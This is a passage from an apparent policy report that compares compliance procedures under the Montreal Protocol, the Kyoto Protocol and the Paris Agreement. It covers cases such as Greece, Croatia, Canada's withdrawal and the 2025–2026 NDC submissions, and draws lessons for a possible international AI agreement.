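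It is hard to tell how much the export limits contributed to Russia's eventual compliance, because the funding arrived in the same period and the factories couldn't have changed over without it. Still, the case shows that help and restrictions can work together.

### Libya completes its plan

In 2015 the parties found that Libya had exceeded its HCFC limits, and they accepted a plan of action. Libya brought its consumption back within the limits despite years of political division and armed conflict. The committee kept the case open anyway, because Libya had also promised to ban the purchase of air conditioners containing HCFCs and to consider banning their import.

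The committee discussed the purchase ban at length in July 2025. Libya's environment minister had told ministries and public institutions in 2023 to stop buying such equipment, but had issued no formal decree and hadn't covered private buyers. Some committee members thought this was enough, while others doubted that an instruction to government offices amounted to a ban. Libya explained that its laws didn't permit a ban on buying goods already on the market. It had, however, banned imports of the equipment in March 2025.

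The committee congratulated Libya on returning to compliance but asked for more details, including whether it had stocks of the old equipment. By that autumn Libya had replied that inspectors had found very few HCFC units on sale in Benghazi, Misurata and Tripoli, and that, according to official data for 2024, HCFC-22 units made up 0.4 percent of imports through the port of Misurata. The parties adopted a further decision on Libya in November 2025, and the country was no longer among the committee's follow-up cases in July 2026.

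Much of the credit may belong to the market. Libya reported that air conditioners without HCFCs were cheaper and already dominated sales, so the government was banning a product that few people still bought. But for years after Libya's consumption had fallen, the plan did keep the government working on its remaining promises, which it might otherwise have neglected for more urgent problems.

### When benchmarks work

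Yearly targets seem to work best when a government can obtain a substitute. Libya's importers could buy cheaper equipment, and Russia eventually received money to replace its production. North Korea had neither the equipment nor a legal way to import it, a problem that yearly targets don't solve, however closely a committee monitors them.

The timing of the aid also matters. North Korea's plan set dates for the cuts but not for the assistance, and it had no alternative targets if the assistance never came. A better plan would have separated what the government could do alone, such as controlling imports and training technicians, from what it could do only with new equipment. The committee could then have distinguished a refusal to cooperate from an inability to buy machinery, both of which appeared as the same missed benchmark under the actual plan.

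Benchmarks also need a quantity that officials can count. Customs officers can record the weight of a refrigerant shipment, and other countries' export reports offer a partial check. Even then, some 30 ODP-tonnes in the North Korean figures remained unexplained. A plan of action for an AI breach would need a similarly countable quantity and a way to check it without relying on the government under review.

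The threat of suspension adds pressure only if the country wants something that the other parties control. Russia wanted money and export markets. Sanctions had already cut North Korea off from the money, and the trade it stood to lose was tiny, so three cautions and a suspension gave it little reason to change course.

It is hard to say how often a plan causes a country to comply, because governments that write a good plan probably meant to comply anyway, and nobody has a comparison group of similar countries without plans. In an extreme case, Israel submitted a plan in March 2026 whose target was for 2025, a year that had already ended with consumption well below the limit.

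Kazakhstan offers a better test because its plan runs for longer. It exceeded its HCFC limits in 2015 and 2016, and in 2017 the parties accepted a revised schedule with commitments up to 2030. It reported consuming 0.25 tonnes in 2024, within its target. Its target for 2025 was zero, apart from a few permitted uses, and by July 2026 it hadn't sent its data for that year.

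## What did the Kyoto Protocol gain by adding an enforcement branch?

Governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 under the UN's climate convention (UNFCCC). It limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, including most formerly communist European states. Each country received an emissions allowance for 2008 to 2012. A country that expected to exceed its allowance could buy spare allowance from another country, or credits from projects that cut emissions abroad.

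Emissions trading under the Kyoto Protocol depends on accurate accounts, because a country that underestimates its emissions can sell allowances it needs itself. Trading also gave the parties a way to respond to poor accounts, since they could withhold access to it. Under the Montreal Protocol, one committee handles every kind of non-compliance, but the Kyoto parties split their Compliance Committee into a facilitative branch, which advises, and an enforcement branch, which applies fixed consequences.

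### How the two branches divide the work

Under UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), the enforcement branch decides whether an industrialised country has exceeded its allowance, failed to estimate and report its emissions properly, or stopped meeting the conditions for trading. It also settles disagreements between a country and its reviewers about corrections to the country's emission figures.

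The facilitative branch can advise any party, including developing countries, which had no emission limits. It also examines whether industrialised countries are trying to limit the harm their climate policies do to developing countries, and whether they buy emission units abroad only to supplement cuts at home.

The facilitative branch also provides early warning. It can offer help to a country that is on course to exceed its emission limit before or during the five-year period, whereas the enforcement branch can penalize the country only after the period ends and reviewers have checked the figures. Poor emissions reporting usually goes straight to the enforcement branch.

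Each branch has ten members, who serve as individuals, whereas members of the Montreal committee represent their governments. Members of the enforcement branch need legal experience. If members can't reach consensus, a decision needs three-quarters of the votes. In the enforcement branch, it also needs majorities among both the members from industrialised countries and the rest, so neither group can outvote the other.

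### From a reviewer's question to a decision

A party can report itself or another party, but the enforcement cases described below all began with expert review teams, which check the reports that industrialised countries submit. If a country doesn't resolve a problem that a team finds, the team lists it as a "question of implementation" in its own report, which the secretariat passes to the committee. The chairs and vice-chairs of the two branches then decide which branch will handle the question. No government has to accuse another, and the secretariat doesn't have to decide whether a case is worth raising.

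The rules set deadlines for each step, with shorter ones for cases about access to trading:

| Step | Ordinary case | Case about access to trading |
|---|---|---|
| Branch decides whether to take up the question | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Country makes a written submission | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Hearing, if the country wants one | within 4 weeks of the request or submission | within 2 weeks of the request or submission |
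| Branch adopts a preliminary finding | within 4 weeks of the submission or hearing | within 6 weeks of notifying the country, or 2 weeks of the hearing if that is sooner |
| Country responds to the finding | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Branch takes its final decision | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |

If everybody uses all the time allowed, an ordinary case takes about 35 weeks and a case about trading about 14.

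Unlike the Montreal committee's recommendations, the branch's decisions don't need the approval of the assembly of all the parties. A country can appeal to the assembly only against a finding that it exceeded its allowance, not against one about its reporting. It has 45 days to appeal and must argue that the procedure was unfair. The decision stays in force during the appeal, and the assembly can override it only by a three-quarters majority, after which the matter goes back to the branch.

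### The penalties

If a country's reporting falls short, the branch declares it non-compliant and asks for a plan within three months. The plan must analyse the causes, list remedies and set a timetable of no more than a year. If the country also fails to meet a condition for trading, the branch suspends it from emissions trading and from the two schemes for project credits.

Exceeding the allowance has three consequences:

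- The branch deducts 1.3 times the excess from the country's allowance for the next period.
- The country must submit a compliance action plan within three months, showing how it will meet its next limit. The timetable can run for up to three years, and the country reports on its progress every year.
- The country may not sell any of its allowance until it shows that it will meet its next limit. It can still buy.

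Suppose a country has an allowance of 500 million tonnes and emits 510 million. After the reviewers finish checking the final year, the country has another 100 days to comply by buying units to cover the extra 10 million tonnes. If it doesn't, the branch deducts 13 million tonnes from its allowance for the next period, so an allowance of 480 million tonnes would fall to 467 million.

The extra 3 million tonnes work like interest on a loan. If five years pass between the excess and the deduction, the rate is a little over 5 percent a year. Without the extra deduction, a country could postpone its cuts from one period to the next without penalty.

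However, the deduction works only if the country has an allowance for the next period. Governments negotiated the limits for each period separately, and any government could decline to take one. If a country had no limit for the second period, the branch had nothing to deduct the 13 million tonnes from. A country that did accept a limit could try to negotiate a looser one to make up for the deduction.

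The enforcement branch's legal basis was also weak. Article 18 of the Protocol requires an amendment for any compliance procedure with binding consequences. The parties adopted the rules in 2005 by an ordinary decision and planned to decide on an amendment by 2007, but never adopted one.

Suspension from trading avoids both problems in practice, because it takes effect immediately and the other parties can refuse to recognise a suspended country's trades.

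### Greece, 2008

Greece was the first country to go through the whole procedure. Its case concerned its national system, the offices and staff that estimate the country's emissions. In the first half of 2007 the environment ministry took over the technical work from a contractor, and by early 2008 it had handed part of that work to another organisation.

Reviewers examined Greece's first report under the Protocol during this change. According to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008), they couldn't tell who was responsible for what, had no information on how the old team had passed on its knowledge, and had no chance to meet the new staff. Greece had also submitted one of its annual inventories more than seven months late.

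The committee received the question on 31 December 2007. The enforcement branch invited four experts, two of whom had been on the team that reviewed Greece, and held a two-day hearing in March. On 6 March it found by consensus that Greece wasn't complying. It acknowledged that Greece had made progress, but it wanted reviewers to visit the country and examine an inventory that the new system had produced.

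Greece sent another submission in April. The branch replied that submitting the next inventory on time wouldn't in itself prove that the system met the rules. On 17 April the branch confirmed its finding by eight votes to one and suspended Greece from trading. The case had taken just over fifteen weeks.

Greece submitted its plan on 16 July, but in October the branch decided that the plan contained too little information to assess and asked for a new one. On 27 October Greece sent a revised plan and asked the branch to restore its access. The branch did so on 13 November (UNFCCC, *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties*, 2009), after Greece had been out of the market for almost seven months.

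Nobody accused Greece of hiding emissions or exceeding its allowance. Its problem was the sort of administrative trouble that Chayes and Chayes expected to lie behind most non-compliance, and its plan resembles a Montreal plan of action. But Greece lost something valuable as soon as the branch ruled, and got it back by fixing the problem. It is less clear how much the suspension sped up the repair, because Greece had begun reorganising its system before the branch made any finding.

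### Croatia and the later cases

Croatia and its reviewers disagreed over how to calculate its emissions allowance and the reserve of units that each country had to keep back from sale. The enforcement branch ruled against Croatia on 26 November 2009, three months after receiving the case, and suspended it from trading.

Croatia resisted the ruling for two years. In November 2011 the branch decided that Croatia's plan still didn't meet the ruling's requirements. According to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012), Croatia accepted the reviewers' figures on 27 December, the secretariat entered them in its database three days later, and the branch restored Croatia's access in February 2012.

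Advice and money would have been of little use to Croatia, which knew how to do the calculation but disagreed about the answer. The dispute needed a ruling, and the enforcement branch gave one. But the pressure to comply can't have been overwhelming if Croatia withstood it for two years.

Three further suspensions followed in 2011, all over national systems for estimating emissions:

| Country | Suspended | Restored | What restored its access |
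|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | April 2008 | November 2008 | A revised plan |
| Croatia | November 2009 | February 2012 | Acceptance of the reviewers' figures |
| Romania | August 2011 | July 2012 | An approved plan, three progress reports and expert advice |
| Ukraine | October 2011 | March 2012 | An approved plan, then expert advice after the branch had deferred its decision for a month |
| Lithuania | December 2011 | October 2012 | A new review, after the branch had refused its first request |

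Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania had good reason to hurry. Their emissions had fallen far below 1990 levels as their heavy industry shrank, which left them with spare allowances to sell. Suspension therefore put more pressure on them than it later could on North Korea.

The refusals also suggest that filing a plan wasn't enough for a country to regain access. Ukraine had to wait because it hadn't yet carried out all its measures. Lithuania regained access only after reviewers re-examined its system in September 2012.

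Slovakia's case in 2012 ended more mildly. Reviewers objected to the country's estimates for road transport and several industrial gases, and wanted to substitute their own. The branch rejected the correction for road transport and accepted the one for the gases. It found that Slovakia had a system but that parts of it had worked badly, so the country had to submit a plan but kept its access to trading.

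The enforcement branch mostly protected the accounts on which the market depended, and it did this fairly quickly. None of these six cases was about emissions above an allowance, so they don't show whether the 1.3 deduction would have made a country cut its emissions.

### Why the facilitative branch had so little to do

The UNFCCC's *Questions of Implementation*, a list of the committee's cases, has twelve entries for the enforcement branch and one for the facilitative branch. The single entry dates from May 2006, when South Africa complained on behalf of China and the G77, the main group of developing countries in UN negotiations. South Africa said fifteen countries, including Canada, France, Germany and Russia, were late with their national communications, the reports in which governments describe their climate policies.

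The branch spent three weeks considering whether to take up the complaint. It dropped the cases against Latvia and Slovenia, which had submitted their reports by then. For the other thirteen countries, it failed to reach a three-quarters majority either to proceed or not to proceed, so it made no decision. If all ten members vote, three are enough to block both outcomes.

Eleven years later, the facilitative branch reviewed its record in UNFCCC's *Experience of the facilitative branch of the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee* (2017). No country had reported itself to the branch, no questions from review teams had reached it, and the enforcement branch had never referred a case to it. Some countries facing the enforcement branch had asked to be transferred to the facilitative branch, but the enforcement branch refused as long as they had unresolved problems with mandatory rules. Non-governmental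 organisations could submit information but never had.

The committee had also asked the assembly in 2007 and 2009 what to do about late reports. The assembly urged the countries concerned to submit them but gave the committee no guidance.

So the branch began writing letters, including one to Monaco in July 2010 that offered help with an overdue report. Monaco promised the report by early November, missed that date, received a second letter and submitted the report in March 2011. When Monaco was late again in 2014, the branch wrote again. Monaco explained the delay and said it needed no support. That same year, Slovenia submitted an overdue report before the branch had written to it.

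A reminder may have helped in Monaco's case, but Kyoto's facilitative branch had little else to offer. A country that reported its own non-compliance under the Montreal Protocol could hope for money, but the facilitative branch controlled no fund and could only help a country look for assistance elsewhere. Most of the countries with emission limits could afford their own experts anyway.

### Did the penalties drive Canada out?

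Canada first came before the enforcement branch in April 2008 over its national registry, the electronic ledger that records a country's units. Reviewers had found that, as of the day they published their report, the registry didn't meet the rules. The branch held a hearing on 14 June and dropped the case the next day.

Canada's emissions were a much bigger problem. Its limit was 6 percent below its base-year level, but projections for 2008 to 2012 put its emissions 21 percent above that level. Canada also told reviewers it didn't plan to use many foreign units to close the gap.

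The gap came to 27 percent of base-year emissions for each year of the period. The deduction would have been 1.3 times that, or about 35 percent. If Canada had accepted the same limit for a second period of the same length, it would have had to keep its emissions about 41 percent below the base year.

The facilitative branch discussed Canada in October 2011 but agreed only to keep considering the matter. In December Canada gave notice that it was withdrawing from the Protocol. The branch sent its first letter, asking whether Canada wanted advice, on 9 February 2012, when four of the commitment period's five years were over.

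Canada's chief climate negotiator, Guy Saint-Jacques, replied that there was "little value in further engagement", because Canada would no longer be a party by the time the committee assessed compliance. The branch closed the matter in October 2012, and the withdrawal took effect on 15 December, sixteen days before the commitment period ended.

The reply and the timing suggest that Canada wanted to avoid a formal finding. Critics of enforcement can therefore argue that Kyoto's penalties drove out a member, although the penalties themselves would have done Canada little harm. Canada could have escaped the deduction by staying in the Protocol and declining a limit for the second period, as Japan and Russia did. It had no surplus to sell, so a ban on selling would have cost it nothing. The remaining penalties, a declaration of non-compliance and an action plan, would have been embarrassing but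 inexpensive.

Peter Kent, the environment minister who announced Canada's withdrawal, said staying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. That was roughly what Canada would have had to pay for enough foreign units to comply. Kyoto had no fines, although some news reports called the sum a penalty.

Canada may also have withdrawn because of concerns about competition. The United States, its largest trading partner, never joined the Protocol, and China had no emission limit under it. Saint-Jacques's letter praised the 2009 Copenhagen Accord for including all major economies, and described new Canadian car rules as part of a common North American standard. Canada's new target for 2020, 17 percent below 2005 levels, matched the American one. These reasons fit what Canada did, although a government defending its withdrawal would naturally choose respectable ones. Japan's decision also supports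 this explanation, since Japan refused a second limit even though it was on course to meet its first.

The facilitative branch had also looked at Austria, Croatia and Italy, whose projections raised doubts about whether they would meet their emissions limits. All three stayed in the Protocol despite facing the same possible penalties as Canada, and by 2014 the branch considered them on track. Their problems were less severe than Canada's, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the prospect of penalties alone doesn't make a country leave.

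The most plausible reading is that Canada gave up its target because of the cost and its competitors, and that the enforcement branch influenced when and how it left. Help wouldn't have kept Canada in the protocol, because it had capable officials and plenty of money but had decided not to spend that money on meeting its target.

A state with a leading AI industry could do the same if an AI agreement allowed withdrawal on a year's notice and its committee took more than a year to reach a finding. The Kyoto committee put off deciding how Canada's withdrawal affected the years when it was still a party. An AI agreement could settle that in advance by letting its committee rule on anything a state did before it left, although the committee would still need some way to make a former member care about the ruling.

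## What can the Paris Agreement's compliance committee do?

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each party decide how far to cut its emissions. Each party writes a climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), submits a new one every five years, and reports on its progress. The parties did not want the fixed limits or the penalties of the Kyoto Protocol.

Article 15 creates the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee, a body of experts with twelve members and twelve alternates, according to EnviroNews Nigeria (2025). The committee must be transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive, and take account of what each country is able to do. The detailed rules, which the parties adopted in 2018 as decision 20/CMA.1, also forbid it to impose penalties or settle disputes.

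### What the committee may examine

A party can bring its own difficulties to the committee, but it can't complain about another party. The committee must also open a case itself if a party fails to do one of the following:

- Submit an NDC and keep a current one in the public registry.
- Submit its mandatory reports on its emissions, its progress and, for developed countries, the support they have given to poorer ones.
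- Take part in a session where other parties ask about its progress.
- For developed countries, announce every two years what climate finance they expect to provide.

The Paris committee mostly deals with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a party has submitted a required report. Unlike Kyoto's facilitative branch, it must take up a late report. In April 2025, less than two months after the deadline for new climate plans, it opened cases on 171 parties that hadn't submitted one, and another 37 cases over missing reports.

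None of those 208 cases concerned the announcements of future climate finance. The committee's members disagree about which countries count as developed, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025). Some would rely on how a country describes itself in its report, and others on a list in the 1992 climate convention.

If a party has reported but its reports don't follow the rules, the committee can act only on "significant and persistent inconsistencies", and only if the party consents. It relies on the recommendations in expert reviews of the reports and on the party's comments. By July 2026 the committee had 43 of these reviews but no agreed criteria for "significant" or "persistent", according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026). This is partly because the first reports were due at the end of 2024, so errors have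 had little time to persist. The need for consent is a more lasting obstacle, because a government that doesn't want questions about its figures can refuse.

The committee can't judge whether a country's target is adequate or whether the country met it. When it deals with a country's failure to submit a plan or report, the rules bar it from considering the document's content. A country can therefore satisfy the committee even if it plans to let its emissions grow or misses its target, as long as it submits the plan and reports the miss.

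Even the duty to submit a plan isn't entirely clear. The treaty requires "successive" plans (NDCs). Some committee members think each new plan must run to a later date than the last, while others would accept another kind of improvement. The members agreed that a new plan must date from after December 2023, when the parties finished their first joint review of progress, because each plan has to take that review into account.

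### What it can do about a missing plan

Paragraph 30 of the rules lists five measures. The committee can:

- Talk to the party to identify its difficulties, make recommendations and share information, including on how to obtain money, technology and training.
- Help the party deal with the bodies that provide these.
- Recommend solutions and, if the party consents, pass the recommendations on to those bodies.
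- Recommend that the party draw up an action plan, and help to write it if the party asks.
- Issue findings of fact about missing plans, reports and the other omissions on which it must open a case.

Most of this resembles item A of the Montreal Protocol's list, but the Paris committee has no accompanying fund and can only introduce a country to possible donors. It can't suspend anything. Its closest equivalent to a caution is a finding of fact, and anyone can already look up in the registry whether a country has submitted a plan.

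In practice, the committee has mainly written letters. It asked the 171 parties to explain by 22 September 2025 why they were late, and reminded those that replied that it couldn't change the original deadlines. The explanations included late funding, gaps in emissions data, staff changes, slow procurement, lengthy cabinet approval and armed conflict. These are close to the causes Chayes and Chayes predicted, though a government that had made no effort would probably give similar explanations.

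In autumn 2025, four parties talked to the committee about their problems. They met by video because there was no money to meet in person. Representatives of funding and training bodies joined the calls if the party wanted them. One of the four had submitted its plan by March 2026. In July the committee was still looking for ways to help the other three.

The committee has also approved a guide to resources for writing plans and reports. But in July 2026 its members were still considering how to use the measures in paragraph 30, and UNFCCC's *Provisional Agenda and Annotations* (2026) lists the subject for discussion again in September.

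### The record so far

Only 18 of 195 parties met the 10 February 2025 deadline for the latest round of plans. The table shows how the number of submissions grew. The figures come from the committee's 2025 annual report, UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026), the report on the July 2026 meeting, and a draft decision from that year's climate conference, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026).

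| Date | Parties with a new plan | Parties without one | Plans submitted since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | 24 | 171 | – |
| 18 July 2025 | 32 | 163 | 8 |
| 2 October 2025 | 65 | 130 | 33 |
| 27 March 2026 | 139 | 55 | 75 |
| 10 July 2026 | 149 | 45 | 10 |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 | 27 | 18 |

Reporting went better. Of the 119 parties that must submit transparency reports, 105 had submitted everything by July 2026. The least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose, so the committee opens no cases on them.

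Attendance at the question sessions is lower. Only 49 parties had taken part by July 2026, although all are required to. If a party is more than a year late with its report, the secretariat is supposed to arrange a session for it anyway.

### The dispute over naming silent countries

At its March 2026 meeting, the committee counted 28 parties that had sent it no information despite several reminders. It decided to write to each one, and discussed whether its next report should name those that had still neither submitted the missing documents nor replied. Members disagreed and postponed that decision.

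By July the number was down to 12. The members disagreed again about whether to name the 12 in the annual report. They invited them to a consultation in September and agreed to decide then, depending on how they responded. Observers had to leave for this part of the meetings, and the reports don't identify who objected to naming.

The registry already showed which countries had no plan, so naming them would reveal only that their governments had also ignored the committee's letters. That weakens the objection that publishing a list of offenders looks like a punishment, which the committee isn't supposed to impose.

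In September the committee decided to name the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea in a note in its annual report, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, which relays a Climate Home News story. By then only these three had neither submitted a plan or report nor answered any message. The committee said it was naming them to encourage engagement, acknowledged that limited capacity might explain the delay, and invited all three to a meeting in early 2027. North Korea had also ignored the Montreal committee, but the Paris committee cannot resort to a trade suspension.

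The Congolese government formally submitted its plan during the climate conference in Antalya that November, about a month after the committee had named the government. The plan aims to keep emissions 21 percent below what they would otherwise be in 2035, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). That account does not link the timing to the committee, and governments often present their plans at these conferences anyway.

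The conference itself added little pressure. The parties would have used its main political decision to urge countries without a plan to submit one as soon as possible, without naming any of them, but they failed to agree on the text, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union's insistence on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. They were writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that often criticizes rich countries. They also report that the parties couldn't agree on guidance about what an NDC should contain and postponed the subject to their next session.

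### Would the plans have come anyway?

In *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the “Era of Implementation”* (2026), the think tank C2ES credits the committee with "aiding the submission of 106 NDCs" and with significantly increasing compliance.

C2ES's number doesn't match the committee's own reports, which show 8, 33, 75 and 10 new plans between April 2025 and July 2026, or 126 in total. C2ES's other figures also give 126, since it says that 171 parties had no plan at the start and 45 still had none. It also refers to 208 non-compliant parties, which is more than the treaty has. The correct figure is 208 cases, because a party that missed both its plan and its report counts twice.

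So C2ES undercounts the new plans. A bigger problem is that "aiding" implies the committee helped bring them about, when the committee closes a case whenever the plan arrives, whether or not its letters had any effect. The secretariat makes a similar unsupported inference in UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), which says that the committee could "see firsthand the results of its work" in March 2026.

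The timing suggests that other events mattered more. Only eight plans arrived in the three and a half months after the committee opened its cases. Submissions then sped up before the UN compiled its 2025 overview of national plans, and 64 parties submitted theirs in time for it, according to UNFCCC's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms*. The committee's deadline for replies fell in the same period, so the deadline may have helped a little.

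The largest group, 75 plans, came in the six months that included the 2025 climate conference in Belém. The European Union and its 27 member states account for 28 of the 75, but they share one plan, which they submitted just before the conference. Their governments had been arguing about the target for months, and a letter from a committee of experts probably did not settle the argument.

The transparency reports allow a rough comparison, because the committee opened cases only on countries that were obliged to report. Of the 37 parties with such a case, 23 (62 percent) had submitted their missing reports by July 2026. Of the 61 least developed countries and small island states that hadn't reported by April 2025, 14 (23 percent) did so over the same period. Pressure from the committee might explain some of the difference, but the first group also had a legal duty to report and, on the whole,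 more staff and money. Both groups submitted most of their reports between October 2025 and March 2026, which again suggests that something other than the committee's letters determined the timing.

The evidence that the committee changed behaviour is stronger for the parties that had been silent. Nine of the 12 replied or submitted something between July and the annual report, after ignoring reminders for more than a year. Some may have been finishing their plans for Antalya anyway. But a government has little reason to answer an old letter unless ignoring it has become awkward, and replying was the easiest way to stay off the list. So the threat of publicity probably produced some replies, though not necessarily any plans.

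Nobody can reliably estimate how many of the 126 plans exist because of the committee. Governments would probably have submitted most of them without it, and it probably prompted some governments that had no strong reason to delay to submit theirs sooner.

### The case for and against the design

The best argument for the Paris procedure is that nearly every country accepts it. The treaty's 194 parties include rivals that would never let one another judge their climate policies. Since the committee can't punish anyone, a government can admit without penalty that it has no emissions data or that its ministries can't agree. The committee can then look for patterns across countries and report them to the assembly of the parties. Because cases open automatically, nobody has to accuse a powerful state. An AI agreement could likewise open cases automatically when declarations are overdue.

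There are reasons to doubt each part of this. The Montreal Protocol's membership is just as wide even though its parties can suspend trade, so a treaty can attract every country without ruling out penalties. Twenty-eight governments didn't answer the Paris committee for about a year, even though they had nothing to fear from answering. The committee has collected a long list of difficulties, but by July 2026 it still hadn't agreed on what makes a problem systemic.

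The most serious objection is that full compliance with these duties would achieve little. In October 2026 the UN added up the plans of 154 parties, which cover 71 percent of global emissions. The plans would cut emissions by 6 percent by 2035, whereas limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a cut of about 60 percent from 2019 levels, according to The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). Yet all 154 parties have done everything the committee can ask of them regarding plans. Downs and colleagues illustrated this problem with their orchestra example.

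The committee cannot fairly be blamed for this, because the parties deliberately gave it no authority over the size of their targets. They have asked it to review its rules and make recommendations by November 2027. It could propose clearer deadlines or a standard practice on naming. But it could not judge the content of the plans unless the governments that refused it that power in 2018 changed their minds.

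The committee also cannot act once a country leaves the agreement, because its procedure binds only members. The United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. It had no overdue plan when it left, because it had submitted its new one in December 2024, under the previous president. Its departure is probably why the committee counted 139 plans in March 2026 rather than 140, the sum of 65 and 75. The UN's estimate of the emissions cut by 2035 fell from 10 percent to 6, partly because the United States left and partly because actual plans replaced modelled ones.

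In July 2026 the committee noted with concern that the registry still labelled as "active" some plans from countries that are no longer, or not yet, parties to the agreement. It asked the secretariat to look into the labels.

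## How much of the committees' work concerns missing reports?

All 208 cases that the Paris committee opened in April 2025 concerned missing documents, because its rules let it open few other kinds of case on its own initiative. The Montreal and Kyoto committees can also examine what a country did, so their caseloads better show which cases reach a committee with wider powers. If most of those cases also concern late paperwork, AI negotiators may learn little from them about deliberate violations.

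### The Montreal committee's first five years

Victor measured how the Montreal committee spent its time by counting lines in the reports of its meetings from December 1990 to December 1995. He sorted the lines by hand, according to whether they dealt with data and whether they concerned a particular country. He left out formalities such as rules of procedure.

In the nine meetings up to October 1994, 84 percent of the lines (1,489 of 1,765) were about data. This category was broad and included a long debate in July 1994 about which countries counted as developing and what should happen when a country corrected its figures. Without that meeting, the share is still 83 percent.

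In 1995 the share concerning missing reports fell to 32 percent. More than half of that year's lines dealt with the five formerly communist countries that had reported themselves. The change followed the treaty's schedule. Countries had to report their baseline data from the start, while the bans in industrialised countries took effect only in 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs.

Some wealthy countries also reported late. In 1994 baseline data were overdue from 51 developing countries and nine others, including Luxembourg. Italy's bureaucracy had severe trouble preparing its reports, and the European Community struggled to calculate its consumption because of trade among its members and concerns about commercial secrets. Most late countries eventually reported. Nine countries had data on the main chemicals that were more than two years overdue in 1994, and only three of them were still that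 late a year later.

### The caseload in 2025 and 2026

The Ozone Secretariat's list of the committee's recommendations had reached number 1,083 by June 2026. The latest 17 come from the autumn 2025 meeting. The table groups these 17 by subject and counts the countries named under each, since one recommendation can cover several countries. The last column gives the same count for the July 2026 agenda. A country can appear under more than one subject.

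| Subject | Recommendations, autumn 2025 | Countries named, autumn 2025 | Countries on the agenda, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing annual data | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Exceeded limits and plans of action | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Changes to a baseline | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Licensing systems | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 20 | 18 |

About a fifth of the country entries at each meeting concerned missing data. Two recent meetings are not a random sample of 35 years' work, but the agendas just before them look similar. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the committee followed up one country's missing data and two plans of action in autumn 2023. A year later it followed up two countries' missing data and three plans, according to UNEP's report of that meeting.

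Much of the committees' other work also concerns records. In July 2025 the committee had 11 requests to change HFC baselines, according to UNEP's report. A higher baseline gives a country higher limits. The Cook Islands had recorded imports of HFC-134a as HFC-143a, a different gas. Correcting this would have lowered its baseline by 12 percent, but the committee wanted more evidence and the country withdrew its request. Kiribati had overlooked an import, and adding it raised the country's baseline by 4 percent. The committee required the licence and an import statement before it agreed to the change.

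The licensing cases are partly about missing reports too, since the committee was asking three countries for information about their licensing systems. EIA's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) explains that these systems should help governments collect the figures they have to report. If baselines and licensing count as record-keeping, then record-keeping accounts for 13 of the 20 country entries in autumn 2025 and 11 of the 18 in July 2026.

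Even a case about an exceeded limit can turn out to be a paperwork problem. Sixteen countries appeared to have exceeded a limit in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's July 2026 report. By then, half of them had cleared themselves without making any cuts, six by correcting their data and two by obtaining new baselines.

These corrections may all have been right, but a government has a strong reason to look for mistakes only when it appears to be over its limit. In 1995 five developing countries consumed too much per person to keep the status that gave them access to the Protocol's fund. Kuwait then found a typographical error in its halon data, Lebanon disputed the UN's population figures, and both ended up below the threshold. The committee advised that Lebanon's own population figures had to be used, although some members had argued a year earlier for rules to stop countries from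 manipulating data in this way.

### What the Kyoto cases were about

Of the 12 enforcement cases on the UNFCCC's list, four concerned systems for estimating emissions (Greece, Romania, Lithuania and Ukraine's first case), two concerned disputed figures (Croatia and Slovakia) and one concerned a registry (Canada). The list gives only the countries' names, so it doesn't show what the other five cases (Bulgaria, Monaco, Kazakhstan, Liechtenstein and Ukraine's second) were about.

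None of the seven cases was mainly about a missing report or an exceeded allowance, but the facilitative branch's only listed case, the G77 complaint, concerned late reports.

Cases under the Kyoto Protocol were more about the quality of reports because the protocol had expert review teams, which the Montreal Protocol lacks. Committees tend to receive the kinds of cases that someone is assigned to look for.

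### Why missing reports are easy to raise

A secretariat can find missing reports by checking a list of parties after the deadline, but it needs evidence from elsewhere to find false ones. Victor found that the Ozone Secretariat checked whether incoming figures were reasonable and contacted the country if they weren't, but raised only missing data with the committee. By the end of 1995, neither the secretariat nor any party had formally questioned the accuracy of a country's data, and the committee had never tried to use its power to check it.

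Eight countries left cells blank in their forms for 2024, so the secretariat asked each of them what the blanks meant, and all eight replied that the blanks meant zero.

Raising a missing report also causes little offence. The secretariat can send every late country the same letter, which needn't suggest bad faith. In the early years, nearly every committee meeting began with a long review of which countries had reported, so missing reports came up without any government accusing another.

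In those years, the committee heard about problems with meeting the limits from the affected countries themselves. Poland expected to run short of CFCs once the European Community stopped supplying them, and asked to import more than its limit in 1994 and 1995. The committee refused. Lithuania's prime minister wrote to the secretariat asking for five more years to carry out some of the controls. Both governments came forward because they wanted something they could get only by admitting the problem, a reason that a government with a secret factory would not have.

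### Why the caseload says little about cheating

A concealed violation is therefore unlikely to become a case. Suppose 20 countries report late and five openly exceed their limits. If the committee resolves 23 of these 25 cases, its success rate is 92 percent. If another ten countries cheat in secret, the committee has corrected only 23 of 35 violations, or 66 percent, but its recorded success rate is still 92 percent.

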